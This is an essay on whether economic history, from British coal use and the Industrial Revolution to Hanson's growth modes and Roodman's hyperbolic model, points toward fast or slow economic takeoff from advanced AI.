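England and Wales used 84 petajoules of coal in 1700, 409 in 1800 and 1,689 in 1850, by which time coal supplied more than nine tenths of all energy. Bouscasse and colleagues think nothing like this would have been possible without steam power or some other energy source that needed little land. This need not conflict with Crafts's finding that steam added almost nothing before 1830, because most of the early coal was burned for heat rather than to run steam engines. Even if every British steam engine in 1800 had been the wasteful older kind and had run day and night, they would have burned less than a third of that year's coal.

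Whether the escape from scarce land counts as productivity matters little for takeoff speed, because total output grew just as fast either way. On Crafts's figures, British output grew by 0.6 percent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73. The growth rate quadrupled in about a century, without a jump in any particular decade.

### Hanson's three growth modes

The British record covers only one transition, so people who want to know whether another is likely look at much longer histories of the world economy. As Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out, the fast growth of the last two centuries could be a new mode of growth, or just the latest part of a continuous acceleration.

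Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the view that history has distinct modes. In his preferred model, the world economy has had three, each with a steady growth rate:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the larger part of the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
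| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model also estimates how sharply each mode replaced the one before. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over gradually, since better farming freed workers for factories and better factories supplied the farms.

Hanson then asked what would happen if the pattern repeated. Farming doubled output 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. A third estimate, which treats the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, gives 2.1 weeks.

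These estimates are close together only because they all start from the same model. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, which matches the data nearly as well. It gives possible new doubling times of 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1 years, 1 year and 4 years.

The preferred model predicted growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year in 2020, about twice the actual rate, rising later to about 12 percent. Applying Hanson's two factors to the present doubling time of about 25 years implies that output in the next mode would double every five to nine weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

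### One long acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth had been accelerating all along. More people have more ideas, which let the world produce more food, which supports more people. David Roodman developed this approach in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, adding random shocks and testing how well the model fitted. The basic equation is

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

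where *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is one, growth becomes twice as fast whenever output doubles. Roodman estimates a *B* of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before.

Today's doubling time is 25 years, and the next doublings would take about 17, 12, 8, 5 and 4 years. The times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, so output would become infinite after about 79 years, or 50 if *B* were one. Output cannot become infinite, so the curve must fail at some point, and earlier versions already have. One from 1960 predicted an infinite population in the early 21st century, and a similar curve that Hanson fitted reached infinity in 2004.

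The most common explanation for the failure is that richer people stopped having more children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that AI could restore this feedback loop. If machines can do the work of people, including research, extra output can pay for more machines, which produce more output and more ideas. On this argument, growth could accelerate again despite the slowdown of recent decades, but the old trend alone does not imply that it will, because that depends on what AI can do.

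### How much anyone knows about early output

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the claim that growth had been accelerating since the beginning of agriculture. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but the estimates for earlier periods are mostly too unreliable to show whether this speedup was part of a longer trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

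The main datasets are not independent either. Kremer relied on a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Hanson's output figures come mainly from the economist Brad DeLong, who started from population estimates, some of them from the same atlas, and assumed a simple link between population growth and income. Estimates of world output in ancient times are therefore based mostly on guesses about population.

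When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, the range for *B* was about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with both steady growth and considerable acceleration. Adding later data gives a clearly positive *B*, but this doesn't settle the question, because a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year would also give a positive *B*, even though its growth rate changed only once.

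Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, accepted much of this in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He gave an example of how a modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the evidence for acceleration. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if it only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 100, which is much more plausible.

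He still thought acceleration was the better starting assumption because it is simpler. A model with three modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. The most reliable data, from after 1500, also looked to him more like a continuous rise than a sudden switch. Garfinkel replied that a switch lasting a few centuries would look much the same. The years after 1500 were also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas helped populations elsewhere grow.

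Garfinkel's stronger argument is that foraging, farming and industrial economies work so differently that one equation is unlikely to describe them all. Foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Christiano agreed about foraging and farming, but doubted that so many differences between farming and industry had appeared together.

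Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals one, even though any *B* above zero eventually leads to explosive growth. He also reported evidence against his own model. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gives only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. This weakly suggests that growth came in bursts, an idea Roodman said he was open to.

He added that growth in bursts does not imply a calmer future. If a new growth mode doubled output every week or two, the next could arrive within days. Roodman suggested that output might then double in seconds, though Hanson's ratios give one to three hours. By the end of the exchange, Garfinkel considered the two readings about equally plausible. Christiano concluded from history only that a new acceleration may or may not come soon, so forecasters have to look at the technology itself.

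### What each reading implies for the doubling test

A continuous acceleration passes Christiano's test, which requires a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling starts. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55, each doubling takes about a third of the time left until the curve reaches infinity. The four-year doubling would end almost nine years before the curve reaches infinity, and the one-year doubling would start about three years before. The four-year doubling finishes first for any *B* up to two.

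A new growth mode passes the test only if it is slow enough. Suppose a new sector's output simply adds to that of an old economy that hardly grows. Total output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one year if the new sector less than triples each year, but the one-year doubling comes first if the sector grows faster than that. The AI output in the earlier example tripled every year, so it is right at this limit.

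A sector that doubles every two weeks fails the test by a wide margin. Even if it blended with the old economy as gradually as industry did in Hanson's preferred model, output would grow by only about 30 percent, rather than doubling, in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Hanson's simpler model allows new doubling times of one or four years, which would pass the test.

Christiano thinks the automated part of the economy might double every one or two years. In his example, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth when it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. That slow takeoff would depend on his estimate of how fast automation can grow, which ancient history can't confirm. AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions to the test, both before 3000 BC. They fit Hanson's sharp change to farming, but they rest on the same doubtful figures.

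The Industrial Revolution passed the test easily. Crafts's growth rates imply that British output would have doubled in 116 years at its 1760–80 pace, 41 years at its 1780–1831 pace and 29 years at its 1831–73 pace. People could have lived through any of these years without noticing anything unusual in the economy as a whole.

The change was abrupt, however, compared with the pace of growth in the farming era. If output then doubled every 909 years and the move to modern growth took about 200 years, the transition lasted about 22% of one doubling time. The same fraction of today's 25-year doubling time is about five and a half years.

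The farming-era doubling time is uncertain, and a range of 500 to 2,000 years would give an AI transition of between two and a half and ten years. One past transition is not enough evidence that the next must keep the same proportion. But Christiano expects the timing of an acceleration to depend on how fast the economy is already growing, and if he is right, the two centuries that industrialization took are a poor guide to how long the AI transition will take.
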